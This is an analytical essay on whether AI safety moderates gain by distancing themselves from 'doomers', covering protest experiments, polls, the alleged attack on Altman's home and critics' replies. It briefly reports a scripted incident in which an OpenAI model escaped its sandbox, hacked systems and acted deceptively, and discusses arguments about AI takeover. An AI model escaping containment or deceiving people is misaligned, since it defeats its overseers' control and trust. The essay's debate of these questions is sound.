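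None of these researchers tested whether a gain in public support changes how legislators vote. Simpson and colleagues cite research in which protesters first win over the public and the public then influences politicians, which would make even small gains in support worthwhile. In their own work, support for climate moderates rose by about 4 points out of 100.

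## Whether the protest findings apply to AI risk

The protest experiments used invented groups, street tactics and an audience of ordinary people. Amodei is a famous executive, the people he calls doomers mostly write books and essays, and much of his audience works in government. Any of these differences could change what distancing achieves.

### Acts and estimates

KlimaAlarm, the moderate group in the Austrian experiment, gained support by disowning another group's actions. AI radicals seldom act in comparable ways. Members of Stop AI have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices, but Yudkowsky writes and PauseAI holds lawful demonstrations. Moderates mostly object to the radicals' estimates and demands rather than to their actions.

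In the protest research, the closest match to a high catastrophe estimate is the radical agenda in the American experiments, although that agenda didn't include a probability of disaster. It had no detectable effect on support for the moderates. The evidence that radicals help moderates is therefore strongest for vandalism and stone-throwing, which AI radicals mostly avoid.

A climate campaigner can condemn stone-throwing without changing what she says about carbon dioxide, but a moderate who rejects a high estimate of AI risk is making a factual claim that may be wrong. If the dangers that radicals describe start to appear, a moderate who called those radicals hysterical will have to explain himself, and people may trust his next reassurance less.

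AI safety moderates also share some of the radicals' concern about catastrophe. KlimaAlarm could reject the radical group's tactics completely because it used none of them. A moderate who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% thinks the radicals' prediction could come true. She can consistently argue that 95% is much too high, but it is odd for her to treat predicting catastrophe as a sign of crankiness.

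A stated probability can also change what listeners believe, whatever they think of the speaker. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* showed people various arguments that AI is dangerous. One of them said that experts gave "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" to human extinction, and people who read it lowered their estimates. A reader of the study pointed out that this was probably because most participants had started above 5%, so the experts' figure pulled them down.

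The same 5% might raise the estimate of a legislator who started at zero. So a moderate who gives a low number to sound reasonable may reassure a worried voter and alarm a complacent official. The protest experiments mostly measured whether people supported the moderate group, and a moderate could gain support while persuading the audience that there is less to worry about.

A moderate estimate can also sound alarming, and hearing that someone else has said 95% would probably not reassure people. Axios observed in September 2026 that researchers inside a laboratory may use 10% as shorthand for great uncertainty, but almost nobody would accept that risk from an aeroplane or a drug. It compared the warnings to Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

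### When the moderates run the companies

KlimaAlarm, the climate group in the Austrian study, had nothing to sell, whereas Anthropic is a major seller of the technology it warns about. An AI executive's warning also advertises how powerful the product is, and his reassurance helps to sell it.

Many people distrust AI companies. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) cites a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in the United States and four European countries, in which 42% thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind and 33% thought they did. This distrust matters because the Austrian researchers proposed that distancing works by making people feel that a group's members are like them. A technology executive who criticises doomers may seem more sensible to listeners without seeming any more like them.

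The consulting firm Engagious tested executives' warnings directly in two rounds of dial tests in July and August 2026. Separate groups of conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial up or down as they listened to a message. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the first script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

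For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives with an account of a real incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the script, an OpenAI model had escaped its "sandbox" (the isolated environment meant to contain it), hacked others and acted deceptively. Most participants had never heard of this, and many were horrified. Catastrophic risks that had seemed like conjecture in July now seemed plausible.

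The change of script is suggestive, but these were focus groups, and Engagious didn't randomly assign people to one version or the other. It also changed other things between rounds, including an admission that the risks sound like science fiction. The tests do suggest that a moderate who wants conservatives to take catastrophe seriously may gain more from describing an incident than from changing how far he distances himself from Yudkowsky.

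It is less clear whether the speaker's identity matters when no company is involved. In an online experiment about AI's effects on the environment, it made very little difference whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the message. Neither has an AI model to sell, as Amodei does, so the experiment is weak evidence about how people respond to him.

### Praising the benefits

Company leaders often mention the benefits of AI to avoid sounding like doomers. In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) asked almost 6,200 Americans whether they agreed with statements by public figures, without naming the speakers. 38% of voters agreed with Altman's statement that AI would bring enormous gains through faster scientific progress, and 18% disagreed. The investor Marc Andreessen's statement that AI is perhaps the best thing civilisation has created, and that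 developing it is a moral obligation, divided people 32% to 31%. Pope Leo XIV's statement that people who build AI must "cultivate moral discernment" had the most support, with 60% agreeing.

Toscano and Stone conclude that expansive praise of AI has limited appeal. They wrote for the Institute for Family Studies, which has campaigned against federal attempts to stop states from regulating AI. Their figures support the conclusion, but the statements they compared differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, and it is easy to agree with one saying that engineers should have morals. Engagious had a similar result with a script of optimistic claims, as participants didn't believe most of the promises about health, longevity, food and the economy. This fits Amodei's complaint in August that people now find "AI will cure cancer" deceptive.

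Hope may still help if people are hopeful about the remedy. In another experiment, 1,200 Americans read warnings about existential risk from AI in a fearful, hopeful or mixed tone. The fearful version raised their sense of the danger most and had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause. The hopeful version increased support for regulation in general the most, partly because it made people think that regulation would work. If these results hold up, moderates and radicals may each be using the tone that suits what they ask for. But executives who put the benefits first usually express enthusiasm for AI, which is different from hope that a law will make it safer.

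### Officials and the public

Protesters usually try to win over the public in the hope that politicians will follow. Many AI safety moderates skip that step and talk to ministers, legislators' staff or company researchers. In a forum discussion of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, one commenter proposed that people who were worried about AI but disagreed with the book should ask whether its radicalism would help or hurt the mainstream movement. He listed conditions that researchers and campaigners think favour a positive radical flank effect:

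- moderates clearly separate themselves from the radicals;
- the cause already has momentum, so that governments prefer a mild reform now to a harsher one later;
- the issue isn't polarised, so there is no strong opposing side to use the radicals against the moderates.

Another commenter checked AI safety against this list and thought the result was roughly even. He wrote that moderates weren't denouncing the radicals much in public, that the 2023 letter asking for a pause had produced no major change in two years, and that some people in the American administration readily pointed to "radical doomers" to discredit everybody else. He also suspected that the list came from mass movements on subjects the public already cared about, whereas AI moderates mostly try to influence a few key decision-makers.

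If he is right, the experiments did not measure the effect that matters. A voter reading about KlimaAlarm has only a paragraph to judge it by, so the contrast with the neighbouring group strongly affects the voter's opinion. An official who meets Shlegeris can question him and check his answers with other experts, so has less need to judge him by the people he is associated with. But the official also hears from lobbyists paid to blur the difference between moderates and radicals, and one embarrassing quotation from a radical may be enough to end a meeting. None of the protest experiments recruited legislators or their staff, so the size of either effect on officials is a guess.

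Officials may also turn to moderates because they fear what the radicals could do. Haines explained the gains of moderate civil rights groups in much the same way. This only works if the radicals have some power, and AI radicals have had little. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reported a poll of 3,008 registered voters, taken between 29 May and 3 June. Of these voters, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. Since 25% thought extinction likely but ranked other issues higher, only about 2% both expected extinction and put AI in their top two, a group small enough for a politician to safely ignore.

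Trippenbach and colleagues note that when the public gives an issue low priority, elites and institutions mostly decide what happens. That supports the commenter's argument for the period he was describing. The argument would weaken if AI became an issue that decided elections, and some of the conditions for that already exist. When Toscano and Stone randomly varied a hypothetical candidate's party and position on AI, both Trump and Harris voters were more likely to support a candidate who wanted AI companies to be liable for harm to children. A moderate could use that result to press a legislator for safeguards without mentioning extinction or anyone who predicts it.

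### Telling the factions apart

A contrast effect requires an audience that can tell two groups apart. People who follow AI in the news see the groups described less clearly than participants in the American experiments did. Amodei, for example, signed the same extinction statement as Yudkowsky and gives a higher estimate of catastrophic risk than Musk, but he also attacks doomers and gets called one himself.

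None of the polls discussed here asked people to tell moderates from radicals. But most participants in the Engagious groups had never heard of the Hugging Face incident, so it seems unlikely that many could have explained how Redwood Research differs from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

This ignorance could make distancing either more useful or less. Someone who thinks everybody worried about AI wants to bomb data centres may be relieved to hear a moderate say otherwise. Someone who has never heard of the radicals will learn about them from the moderate's denunciation, and may remember only that some strange people worry about AI. Participants in the experiments learned about the radicals whatever the moderates did, but a real moderate has to decide whether to mention them.

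### Tests of AI warnings

Studies have reached different conclusions about whether severe warnings about AI put people off. Trippenbach and colleagues wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, jobs, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. They tested the messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each participant saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

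They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to care about dangers unlike anything they have experienced. Their method can't test those explanations. It also can't show that extinction messages do harm, because one of the six ranked themes has to come last even if all six are persuasive. The ranking does suggest that a campaigner with one minute of a voter's time should choose a different theme.

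Longer exposure to the arguments can produce a very different result. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports on a public event at Harvard in March 2026, which had a talk, a two-sided conversation and questions about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 people who completed surveys before and after, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%. Of the attendees who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them. Among self-described experts, 20% lowered their estimates and none raised them.

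People who spend an evening on a book with that title are not typical, and their median estimate started at 50%, compared with the 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023. Still, the radicals' case did not put off newcomers who heard it at length, even with someone there to argue against it. The experts' response fits Shlegeris's view that specialists are a harder audience, though they may also have already heard the arguments and settled on a number.

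In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of published articles about catastrophic risks and other serious harms from AI, and asked for their views before and after reading it. Afterward, participants had a less favorable view of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing could make AI safe. The results were inconclusive on whether the packet changed their views about humans losing control of AI.

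The finding about society is more reliable because participants answered the same question both times. For safety testing, Hou and colleagues asked different questions before and after, always in the same order, so part of the change may come from the questions themselves. They also had no comparison group that read nothing. If the drop in confidence in testing is real, it is a problem for moderates, because testing before release is one of their main demands. A frightening enough warning might persuade people both that AI is dangerous and that the moderates' remedy won't work.

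The main part of the study is relevant to Amodei's habit of choosing milder words. Hou and colleagues had another 718 people read neutral articles about AI, and varied whether the text described the systems in human terms, such as models that "think" and "make decisions". The wording made little or no difference to readers' opinions. Calling an AI takeover an "autonomy risk" is a different kind of change, but the result gives some reason to doubt that word choice alone changes opinions much in a single reading.

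Engagious also found that participants supported six specific policies, including government testing and mandatory incident reports, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives preferred the specific measures to "more regulation" in general. If support for safeguards depends so little on how likely people think catastrophe is, a moderate may gain little with the public by disputing anyone's estimate.

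These tests vary the theme, content or tone of a warning, but none varies whether a moderate disowns the radicals. An experiment could do this by introducing a radical who either gives a 95% chance of extinction or vandalises a data centre. Depending on the condition, a moderate with a lower estimate would then say nothing about the radical, endorse him, disagree with reasons, or dismiss him as a doomer. Including silence would fill the gap in the Austrian study, and separating disagreement from dismissal would show whether the insult has any effect of its own. Researchers could also describe the moderate to some participants as a company head and to others as an academic.

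The researchers would need to ask participants whether they liked the moderate, how likely they thought a catastrophe was, and what they thought of a specific safeguard, then ask again some weeks later. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the American one (*d* = 0.14), they would need about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.14² = 800 participants in each group. Testing four responses to two kinds of radical would take eight groups, or 6,400 people, and more if the researchers also varied who the moderate is. Finding out whether distancing works better against acts than against estimates would take about twice as many people, if the difference between the two effects were also 0.14.

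### The attack on Sam Altman's home

An attack in April 2026 gave AI safety a closer parallel to the violent radicals in the protest experiments. Prosecutors accuse Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Spring, Texas, of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Altman's San Francisco home on 10 April. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, alleges in *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) that he travelled from Texas to kill Altman. It alleges that he then went to OpenAI's headquarters, struck the glass doors with a chair and said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside.

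According to the complaint, police found him with incendiary devices, kerosene and a document titled "Your Last Warning", which advocated killing the heads of AI companies and their investors and listed names and addresses. Newsday (2026) reported that his writings warned of "impending extinction".

Federal prosecutors charged the man accused of attacking Sam Altman's home with attempting to destroy property with explosives and possessing an unregistered firearm. He also faces eight state charges, including two counts of attempted murder (Courthouse News, *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*). His public defender, Diamond Ward, told reporters that nobody had been injured and that the case was "a property crime at best" (Bloomberg Government, *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*, 2026). He pleaded not guilty to attempted murder on 5 May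 (Associated Press, *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*, 2026).

In July a judge set his preliminary hearing for 19 August. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported Ward's statement that he had been suffering from acute psychosis and was receiving treatment. The charges remain allegations, and the defendant is presumed innocent unless convicted.

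The alleged tactics are as radical as any in the experiments. But KlimaJetzt was an organisation with members and a programme, while the prosecutors' announcement describes one man who asked others to join him. Readers therefore have no radical group to compare with the moderates. They may associate him with everyone who warns of extinction, or not associate him with any of them.

The May 2026 essay *On AI Doom* took a qualified form of the first view, describing Moreno-Gama's actions as extreme but his beliefs as "not that far out of whack" with those of leading figures in AI. Its examples don't quite support this, since it describes him as believing that extinction was nearly certain but quotes Amodei at 25% and Musk at 20%. His beliefs were closer to those of Yampolskiy or Yudkowsky, who have held such views for years without attacking anybody. He differs from them in the attack alleged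 in the complaint.

Condemning the firebombing does not separate moderates from people who want a halt, because both can condemn it. Yudkowsky and PauseAI had rejected violence by individuals long before April, and Yudkowsky's proposal for military strikes concerns governments enforcing a treaty. To use the attack against high estimates, a moderate would also have to claim that such estimates cause violence. Altman came close to claiming this when he called on people that month to "de-escalate the rhetoric". A frightening forecast might well push an unstable person towards violence, which is a good reason to phrase forecasts carefully, but it has no bearing on whether the forecast is correct.

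Officials focused on the crime. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that violence "cannot be the norm for expressing disagreement", whether over politics or technology. The US attorney, Craig Missakian, said prosecutors would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed an attempt to change public policy.

Nobody appears to have surveyed the same people before and after the attack, as researchers did with Just Stop Oil's week of protests on the M25. The Argument began its poll seven weeks after the attack and found that 27% of voters expected extinction, but without an earlier result for the same question, that figure can't show whether the attack made people more or less worried.

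## Whether distancing wins over opponents or concedes the argument

Moderates distance themselves from doomers partly so that opponents of AI regulation will listen to them. If this works, those opponents should treat Amodei better than they treat Yudkowsky, and ideally accept some of what Amodei asks for. Three of the most prominent opponents are Jensen Huang of Nvidia and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and David Sacks, the last of whom became President Trump's adviser on AI. Their public statements show little sign that they do either.

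### What Andreessen, Sacks and Huang said

Marc Andreessen, whose firm has invested billions of dollars in AI companies, in 2023 called the regulation of AI "the foundation of a new totalitarianism" and AI safety critics "a cult" (Hays, 2024, *The CEO of Anthropic blasts VC Marc Andreessen's argument*). In March 2024 he argued that restricting AI means restricting "math, software, and chips". Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, mocked this argument at a conference that November, saying that brains are just maths too, and that by the same reasoning nobody should have feared Hitler. He also told the audience that the models of the time were not smart or autonomous enough to pose much serious risk. Andreessen's representative declined to comment.

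On 14 October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Regulatory capture here means getting the government to write rules that protect a company from its competitors. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups.

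He was replying to "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear", an essay by Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy. The title is balanced, but Clark also described himself as "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading, as Lee (2025) notes in *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

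Huang has criticised Amodei the longest. In June 2025 he said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said, starting with the belief that AI is "so scary that only they should do it" (Fortune, 2025). On a podcast in January 2026 he complained that "very well-respected people" had done a lot of damage with a "doomer narrative, end of the world narrative, science fiction narrative". Windows Central observed that he named nobody, though he did dismiss some of Amodei's claims. TechSpot reported that he also thought it "too simplistic" to dismiss either side entirely.

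That same month Amodei published his own complaint about people whose language was "reminiscent of religion or science fiction". Huang's accusation was nearly the same, but its targets probably included Amodei. Andreessen's "cult" is similarly close to Amodei's "quasi-religious". A moderate who uses these terms against people more worried than he is can hardly object to the terms themselves when someone less worried uses them against him.

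In May 2026 Huang still allowed that people who warned of an AI apocalypse were trying to help, but he thought their predictions would backfire and put some of the blame on chief executives who assume they know everything (Ma, 2026). By September he was harsher, calling AI leaders "irresponsible" for frightening the public, suggesting they had "ulterior reasons", and putting the chance of doomsday at 0%, according to Hong (2026) in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*. He also said he preferred existing laws to new AI regulation, as Revell (2026) reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears*. Two days later he said that predictions of doom "are hurtful", according to Scribner (2026) in *Enough predictions*.

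Huang's tone hardened just after several AI leaders, including Amodei, called for a slowdown. Their earlier moderation may therefore have won them some goodwill that they then lost, but not much, since Huang had already been attacking Amodei for more than a year.

The attacks don't prove that distancing failed, either. Opponents have more reason to attack a company that might get a law passed than to attack a writer they consider a crank, so their hostility could be a sign of Anthropic's influence. Nobody can know whether Sacks would have been ruder to an Anthropic whose leaders talked like Yudkowsky, or would have ignored it.

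However, Sacks and Andreessen make different accusations, and distancing addresses only one. Andreessen accused safety advocates of fanaticism, and a lower estimate or a calmer manner is a partial reply. Sacks accused Anthropic of self-interest, and modest proposals may even make that accusation more believable. A halt to AI development would wreck Anthropic's business, so it would be hard to argue that the company wanted one for profit. But disclosure rules that Anthropic already follows cost it little and could cost a smaller rival more. Amodei notes in his January essay that the two state transparency laws he discusses exempt companies with annual revenue under $500 million. This is good evidence against Sacks's charge, but it concerns the content of the laws and has nothing to do with doomers.

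Huang's 0% estimate also doesn't fully describe his position on safety. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil to AI* (Hong, 2026) reports that by October, Nvidia was stepping in to prevent further security breaches by AI agents. Nvidia could have commercial reasons, but its response suggests that an opponent can accept a specific safeguard after a specific incident while rejecting every estimate of catastrophe, low or high.

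### People who did listen

Other readers treated Amodei as more credible because he criticised both sides. According to UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO’s Technological Adolescence*, he presented himself as "the adult in the room", between doomsday prophets and reckless accelerationists. Kahn's (2026) *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* called the essay a must-read, though more for its remedies than its warnings. Even Zvi Mowshowitz, one of the essay's harshest critics, thought it contained a lot of good material for readers who knew the basics and would listen because Amodei wrote it.

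Amodei also has defenders in the technology industry. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) describes how Hoffman, an investor, spoke up for the company after Sacks's attack. Amodei rejected the accusation and aligned himself with Vice President JD Vance. This was a different kind of distancing, because he stressed his agreement with the government rather than his disagreement with doomers.

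The clearest case of a sceptic who listened is Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas and has testified to congressional committees. Frazier (2026) recommended Amodei's essay to legislators in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, published the day the essay appeared. He praised Amodei as thoughtful and technically knowledgeable, but warned that Amodei had a financial stake in the subject. It seems very unlikely that he would recommend *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in the same terms.

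But Frazier mostly used the essay to argue against regulation. Within hours, he had quoted its passages on doomerism and "the least sensible voices" and applied them to state bills that had nothing to do with extinction. His main example was proposals in Utah and Washington to make companion chatbots remind users, as often as every hour, that they are talking to an AI. He may be right that people would learn to ignore the reminders, but Amodei had been criticising people who demand extreme action to save humanity.

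Frazier also complained that members of Congress kept asking him about exaggerated fears, such as the immediate disappearance of entire jobs, and cited Amodei as believing that adoption would be slower than doomers suggest. But Amodei is one of the main reasons members of Congress ask about disappearing jobs. He does say the effects of powerful AI may lag a few years behind its invention, but in the same footnote he repeats his forecast that AI will disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years.

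Frazier did accept part of Amodei's programme, agreeing that companies have little commercial reason to disclose how they train their models and that governments probably need such information. But he wanted to reserve intervention for "proven, empirical risks at the frontier", which rules out acting on a danger before it has appeared. Amodei therefore won a respectful hearing and some support for disclosure, but he also supplied a quotation for use against other people's safeguards. One article by one law professor can't show which effect is larger.

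### What the critics say Amodei conceded

Critics of the January essay who are more worried than Amodei object less to his lower estimate than to how he describes their position. Zvi Mowshowitz called the description a strawman in places, and said that Amodei used "doomerism" as a slur to lower the status of anyone much more concerned than himself. He thought Amodei was trying to look like the sensible middle while "striking down anyone who speaks too plainly". He also found it ironic that the head of a company called Anthropic would complain about science fiction in an essay that opens with a scene from *Contact*, Carl Sagan's story about aliens.

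Ryan Greenblatt, who works with Shlegeris at Redwood Research, agreed with Amodei's core message that AI poses massive risks and that humanity may well handle them badly. But he puts the chance of an AI takeover at around 40%, and thought Amodei had confused the existence of sensationalist people who think the risk is very high with the idea that the risk is very high. Amodei wouldn't want anyone to judge him by the silliest people who think the risk is low. Greenblatt also wished Amodei had engaged with the pessimists on Anthropic's own alignment team, who would be hard to dismiss as social media personalities.

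Distancing may concede the argument if it leads people to dismiss high estimates without examining the reasons for them. Suppose a legislator reads in Amodei's essay that high estimates come from people who think in a quasi-religious way. When Greenblatt later gives her an estimate of 40%, she already has a reason to discount it, whatever his argument. If someone from Nvidia then tells her that 25% is quasi-religious too, she has no obvious way to tell whether that person or Amodei is using the word correctly.

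Harlan Stewart, who works in communications for MIRI, saw the essay as another example of how the AI industry has talked for two years. In a passage that Mowshowitz reproduced, he accused the industry of dismissing its critics as too theoretical and of defining "empirical evidence" so narrowly that the only option left is to keep building and see what happens. He also argued that companies reverse the burden of proof by asking for definitive proof that their research will destroy the world, when they should have to show that it won't. He added that they predict superhuman AI within years while assuming there will be time to make it safe by trial and error.

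Stewart is partly right about the burden of proof. Amodei wants stronger evidence before drastic action, but he supports limited rules without it. Mowshowitz concedes that very costly measures will need better evidence and more agreement than now exist. But he complains that Anthropic has used the argument for surgical rules against bills that were already surgical, including California's SB 1047.

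Greenblatt suggested that Amodei say separately what a reasonable government should do, given what Amodei knows, and what he thinks is achievable with so little political will. This would meet much of the objection. Greenblatt guessed that the first answer would include very strong action. When someone gives only the second, listeners may mistake a judgement about politics for one about danger.

Another reader asked why Amodei rejects doomerism about AI but accepts similar pessimism about slowing it down. His belief that authoritarian countries would keep going even if others slowed down is also a prediction, based on general incentives, about something nobody has seriously tried. Greenblatt thought a deal in which both sides slow down could be verified and enforced, though it would be harder to manage than the easiest arms control treaties.

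### The single-minded AI

The most specific accusation is that Amodei got the pessimists' argument wrong, and readers can check this against the pessimists' own writing. He writes that their case depends on a hidden assumption that AI models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal" and pursue it in a "clean, consequentialist manner", choosing actions purely for their outcomes. MIRI called this account of the argument a common misconception.

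MIRI is right that its argument doesn't depend on an AI having a single goal. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares consider an AI with millions or billions of preferences, one of which is for free people to get what they want, and they still expect things to go badly. They don't treat disaster as inevitable, since they say it is possible in principle to build an AI that cares about people in the right way, though very unlikely if companies rush.

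A made-up example shows why the number of goals may matter so little. An AI has 1,000,000 units of resources and two goals, paperclips and staples. Each unit it spends on paperclips is always worth 1 point to it. Staples are worth more at first, but their value levels off, so spending *s* units on them is worth a total of 100 × (1 − e^−*s*) points. The AI should switch to paperclips once another unit spent on staples is worth less than 1 point, which happens when 100 × e^−*s* = 1, or *s* ≈ 4.6. So although it has two goals, it spends more than 99.999% of its resources on paperclips. With 100 goals like the one for staples, it would still spend about 99.95% on paperclips.

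By the same arithmetic, if one of those 100 goals were human welfare, people would get 4.6 units, which might be plenty in a large enough universe. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI that cared a little would probably care about slightly the wrong thing. It might grant every human wish until someone wished for humanity's destruction, edit people into something it liked better, or decide that all animals count as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. They call these illustrations, not predictions.

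Amodei has a better case in the second half of his sentence, though. Yudkowsky and Soares do expect a superintelligence to steer the world towards whatever outcome it most prefers, and they think people will flourish only if that outcome includes flourishing people. They argue for this openly, so calling it "hidden" is unfair, but their conclusion does depend on it. Amodei thinks training can select a humanlike persona and teach it how to behave, as well as what to achieve. Such a model might refuse to seize power because seizing power isn't the kind of thing it does, however useful power would be.

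The two sides therefore disagree about whether such a persona would survive as the system became far more capable. Mowshowitz expects an advanced AI to "get over" its psychological complexity, and points out that a virtuous or rule-following system might also conclude that it should gain power. Greenblatt thinks that Amodei generalises too confidently from current models to ones that AI will have helped to build, perhaps by quite different methods. Neither side can test its view yet. Amodei would have represented the dispute better without the word "single".

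### What caused the backlash

Amodei's case for distancing depends on his claim that alarmist language in 2023 and 2024 made a backlash inevitable. Mowshowitz thinks the backlash was mainly "a coordinated effort by power and economic interests", with Andreessen as one of its architects, and that these interests used far more sensational language than the people they attacked. If he is right, distancing addresses the wrong cause, and the same interests will attack moderates as soon as the moderates seem likely to win.

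Mowshowitz offers no more evidence for his explanation than Amodei does for his, but the two lead to different expectations:

| | If alarming language was the cause | If commercial and political interests were the cause | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who turned against AI safety | anyone who heard the language, including the public | people who profit from AI, and the politicians they influence | policymakers lost interest while public concern grew |
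| Whom opponents attacked | mostly radicals | whoever might get rules passed | both, with Anthropic a frequent target |
| What they objected to | cultishness and science fiction | costs, competition and China | both |
| When the attacks increased | after alarming statements | when rules became likely | hard to separate, because both happened in 2023 and 2024 |

The first row favours Mowshowitz, because the public heard the same talk of extinction as politicians did. But the public may never have read the posts Amodei has in mind, which politicians' staff and technology investors are more likely to follow.

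The second row also supports his view, but less than it seems to, because Clark had just said he was "deeply afraid". Sacks was therefore attacking a frightening statement as well as a moderate company.

On the third row, Nate Soares quotes two Republican politicians. Senator Ted Cruz said that regulations would "set the U.S. behind China", and JD Vance said they would "entrench the tech incumbents". Neither quotation mentions prophets or science fiction. However, politicians tend to give their most respectable reasons in public, so someone who privately thought AI safety was a cult might still talk about China.

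A financial motive doesn't prove bad faith. Andreessen and Huang would lose money from strict regulation, but they may also sincerely think the danger is imaginary. Anthropic has as much money at stake as almost anyone, but it supports some rules. Establishing coordination would require lobbying records, donations or internal messages, ideally showing that legislators changed their positions after the money arrived.

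A researcher could test Amodei's explanation more directly by sending legislative staff one of two requests to meet about a disclosure bill, identical except for the opening paragraph. Half the staff would read about extinction and half about fraud and cyber-attacks. If the first group agreed to far fewer meetings, the language would matter regardless of what the lobbyists were doing. Political scientists have often run such experiments with legislators' offices, but nobody seems to have published one on AI risk.

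Mowshowitz adds another possible cause, which is that as time passed, people treated still being alive as proof that the warnings had been overblown. If he is right, a serious incident should revive concern whatever anyone's tone. The Engagious focus groups are weak evidence that it does, since conservatives in them took catastrophe more seriously after hearing about the Hugging Face incident. A change of government also mattered. Trump had been in office for three weeks when the United States declined to sign the Paris declaration in February 2025.

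The two causes could also have made each other worse. A lobbyist trying to defeat a bill gains more from quoting a call for air strikes on data centres than a call for audits. If so, moderates could gain something by disowning the worst quotations. Mowshowitz accepts some of this. He thinks the 2023 letter asking for a pause was a mistake, and that several bills would have covered too many models because their thresholds were too low. But he still thinks most of the people involved were "extraordinarily restrained".

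### Soares's case for speaking frankly

Soares, who runs MIRI, thinks that moderates lose more by sounding embarrassed than radicals do by sounding extreme. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, published about two and a half months before his book with Yudkowsky, he argues that listeners pick up social cues. If a speaker acts ashamed of believing that AI could kill everyone, listeners will treat the belief as shameful. They are more likely to see the threat as obvious and serious if the speaker treats it that way.

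He describes a dinner with an elected official at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest warning they gave was that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. The official replied that he had a much bigger fear, that AI would improve itself and wipe out humanity, and he thought this could begin in as little as three years.

Soares also thinks timid proposals look suspicious. He had advised the drafters of SB 1047 to be more explicit about extinction. After the governor vetoed the bill, one drafter, a friend of his, concluded that it had been slightly too controversial, while Soares concluded that politicians had seen it as ordinary regulation of an ordinary industry. He asks why people who really believed that everyone was going to die would propose annual reports. He admits that he and his friend each took the veto as support for what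 they already thought, so it couldn't settle who was right.

His best evidence is the reception of the book before publication. Soares and Yudkowsky approached seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one said they had no time. People they reached through distant personal connections, including the economist Ben Bernanke, also responded well.

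Soares acknowledges that this evidence is selective. Most people who work in AI and most elected officials declined to comment, and none of the members of Congress who praised the book privately would endorse it publicly. A moderate could take their silence as evidence that blunt talk of extinction is still too risky for politicians, while Soares could take it as evidence that politicians are waiting for someone else to go first. The official at the dinner was already worried, so Soares's frankness didn't persuade him of anything, but it might have persuaded the other guests that they could speak. The friend who had worked on SB 1047 was impressed by the endorsements but noted that what worked in 2025 might not have worked in 2023.

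Moderates can reasonably reply that many of them are less certain than Soares. Someone who thinks catastrophe is 10% likely would mislead her audience by talking as though the danger were obvious. One reader made the related objection that it is generally a mistake to act as if something is obvious when it isn't obvious to the audience. She could still follow Soares's advice, because he says that by courage he means the content of what people say, not their tone. She could tell a legislator plainly that there is a one in ten chance that everyone will die, which is much starker than "autonomy risks".

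Soares himself gave an example of the problem. In the discussion of his post, he wrote that hardly anyone who had studied the issues thought the chance of danger was really small. One reader named a well-informed sceptic whose estimate he remembered as about 1%. Another reader, who was more worried than the sceptic, agreed that Soares's claim was wrong. It was a side remark and easy to correct, but a legislator who had repeated it to a colleague might have been less forgiving of the mistake.

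Overconfident forecasters also lose trust when their predictions fail. Suppose a listener trusts two forecasters equally, and one gives a 90% chance of catastrophe within ten years while the other gives 10%. If ten years pass without a catastrophe, the listener should think the second forecaster is nine times as likely to be the reliable one, because the second gave that outcome a 90% chance and the first gave it 10%. If the catastrophe is extinction, the first forecaster can't gain trust by being right, because nobody will be left to trust them.

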